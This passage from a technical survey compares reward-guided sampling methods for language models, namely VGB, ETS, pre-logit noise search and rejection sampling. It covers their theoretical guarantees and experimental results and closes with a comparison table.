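Requiring the estimate for every prefix to be within a fixed factor of the true value is a strong assumption. Rohatgi and colleagues also prove a result for errors that are small on average over texts drawn from the target. This result doesn't require access to the true score, but its guarantee is much weaker. Except for a set of texts with total target probability δ, the walk produces each text with at least its target probability divided by 48N(1 + ε)²/δ. With N = 100, δ = 0.1 and negligible errors, that divisor is 48,000. The bound on the number of steps grows with N⁵.

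Ordinary training doesn't guarantee even this average accuracy. It reduces the squared error on the base model's texts. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that neither a small average error on those texts nor a small additive error is enough for any efficient algorithm to work. They leave open when standard training methods meet their conditions.

### What VGB achieved in tests

All the experiments used yes-or-no scores, such as whether a string of brackets is balanced. The implementation stops as soon as the walk first reaches a complete text. The theorems don't cover this stopping rule, and it can bias the result. In the three-symbol example, the bias is small. If the final scores are exact and ε is 0.1, the distance from the target stays below about 0.02 at any length, because the walk can revise its early symbols many times before it finishes.

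With trained estimates on the same task, VGB came closer to the target than the token-by-token sampler, and the gap widened as the text got longer. The researchers also tested VGB on a bracket task with a small language model, using an opening unlike most of the training data. They compared it with methods that draw several candidate blocks at a time and select one by estimated value. No setting of those methods beat VGB on both accuracy and variety.

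In the most realistic task, a model with half a billion parameters wrote test cases for a Python function. The researchers compared the lengths of the valid test cases with those under the target distribution. The error was 69.8 for VGB and 92.2 for the token-by-token sampler, a difference of about two standard errors. The two methods were about equal on the types of objects in the test cases and the share of distinct ones.

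VGB also helped without any training when the task was to write sentences that avoid the letter "e". The estimate was zero once an "e" had appeared and otherwise depended only on the number of tokens left. GPT-4o-mini judged VGB's sentences more coherent than those of the usual method, which blocks forbidden tokens. VGB's benefits mostly required more computation. Nobody seems to have tested the walk with a reward model or a translation quality estimator, where the values are harder to learn.

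### Estimating the value on the spot

ETS, the method of Li and colleagues, avoids training a value network by sampling completions during generation. It builds the answer in a few large blocks. For each block, the base model proposes several candidates and completes each one several times. The average of exp(r/β) over a candidate's completions estimates its value, and ETS samples one candidate with probability proportional to these estimates. With a single block, the candidates are already complete answers, so the procedure is the same as soft best-of-n.

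Li and colleagues prove a bound on the distance from the target that shrinks with the square root of the number of candidates and of the number of completions. The bound grows with the number of blocks and rises steeply as β falls. They recommend three completions per candidate, which is far too few for the bound to be very informative.

ETS still raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on mathematics, science and programming from 60.6% to 69.3%, taking 7.4 times as long as ordinary generation. Best-of-n reached 66.3% and took 5.2 times as long, while a model trained with reinforcement learning reached 66.0% with no extra time per answer. On MATH500, ETS scored 72.4%. The Metropolis–Hastings chain for the power distribution scored 70.8% and took about 42 times as long as ordinary generation. Using a small model to write the completions for ETS, with a correction for the difference in probabilities,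 cut its running time to 5.3 times that of ordinary generation, but accuracy fell to 66.5%.

The score in these tests was agreement with the majority answer among the completions. A completion's score therefore depended on which others the method drew, so there was no fixed score r(y) and, strictly speaking, no fixed target. The results support looking ahead before committing to a block, but they provide little evidence about sampling toward an external reward model.

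### Learning where to search

*Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* (Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025) adds random noise to the vector from which the model's last layer computes the next token's probabilities. In each of 32 rounds, the model writes 32 responses with different noise, and a reward model scores them. The next round centres its noise on an average of the previous noise, weighted towards higher-scoring responses.

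Kanai and colleagues' method also uses a tilted target distribution, but over the noise rather than the text. It returns the highest-scoring of all 1,024 responses, so, like best-of-n, it is a way to maximise the score. Its average reward was higher than that of ordinary best-of-1,024 in all 12 combinations of dataset, language model and reward model. In direct comparisons judged by GPT-4, it won in nine combinations, tied in two and lost in one, though several of the margins were small. The method thus obtains more reward per sample, but this is an advantage only if the reward model is reliable at such high scores.

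### The methods compared

The table covers the tilted target for a score that rates only complete texts.

| Method | Scores it uses | Needs token probabilities | Extra training | Parallel | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling | Complete texts | No | None | Fully | Exact if the maximum score is known; M drafts on average |
| Chain with new endings | Complete texts | No | None | Only across chains | Converges; the worst case grows with M and the length |
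| Token by token with estimated values | Partial texts | Yes | Value network | Across texts | Exact only for exact values; errors can compound |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | Partial and complete texts | Only if twists guide the tokens | Twists | Across the population | Converges as the population grows |
| VGB | Partial and complete texts | Yes | Usually a value network | Only across walks | Number of steps polynomial in the length if all estimates are within a fixed factor |
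| ETS | Complete texts | Only with a small helper model | None | Within each block | Converges as candidates and completions increase |
| Noise search | Complete texts | Needs the model's internal vectors | None | Within each round | None for the tilted target |

Power-SMC doesn't fit in the table because its target has no external score. It needs token probabilities but no training.

For someone with a commercial model and a quality estimator, only the methods that need neither token probabilities nor training are practical. Rejection sampling is usually the best of these when M is a few hundred or less, because its samples are exact and independent. The chain becomes a good option when M is larger and good texts can be built piece by piece. A value network isn't worth training for a single prompt, but it may be for a service that applies the same score to millions of prompts.

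No published experiment appears to compare all these methods using the same tilted target, reward model and amount of computation. Zhao and colleagues' bounds on log Z would make such a comparison possible on small problems, where rejection sampling can still produce the exact sample the bounds require.
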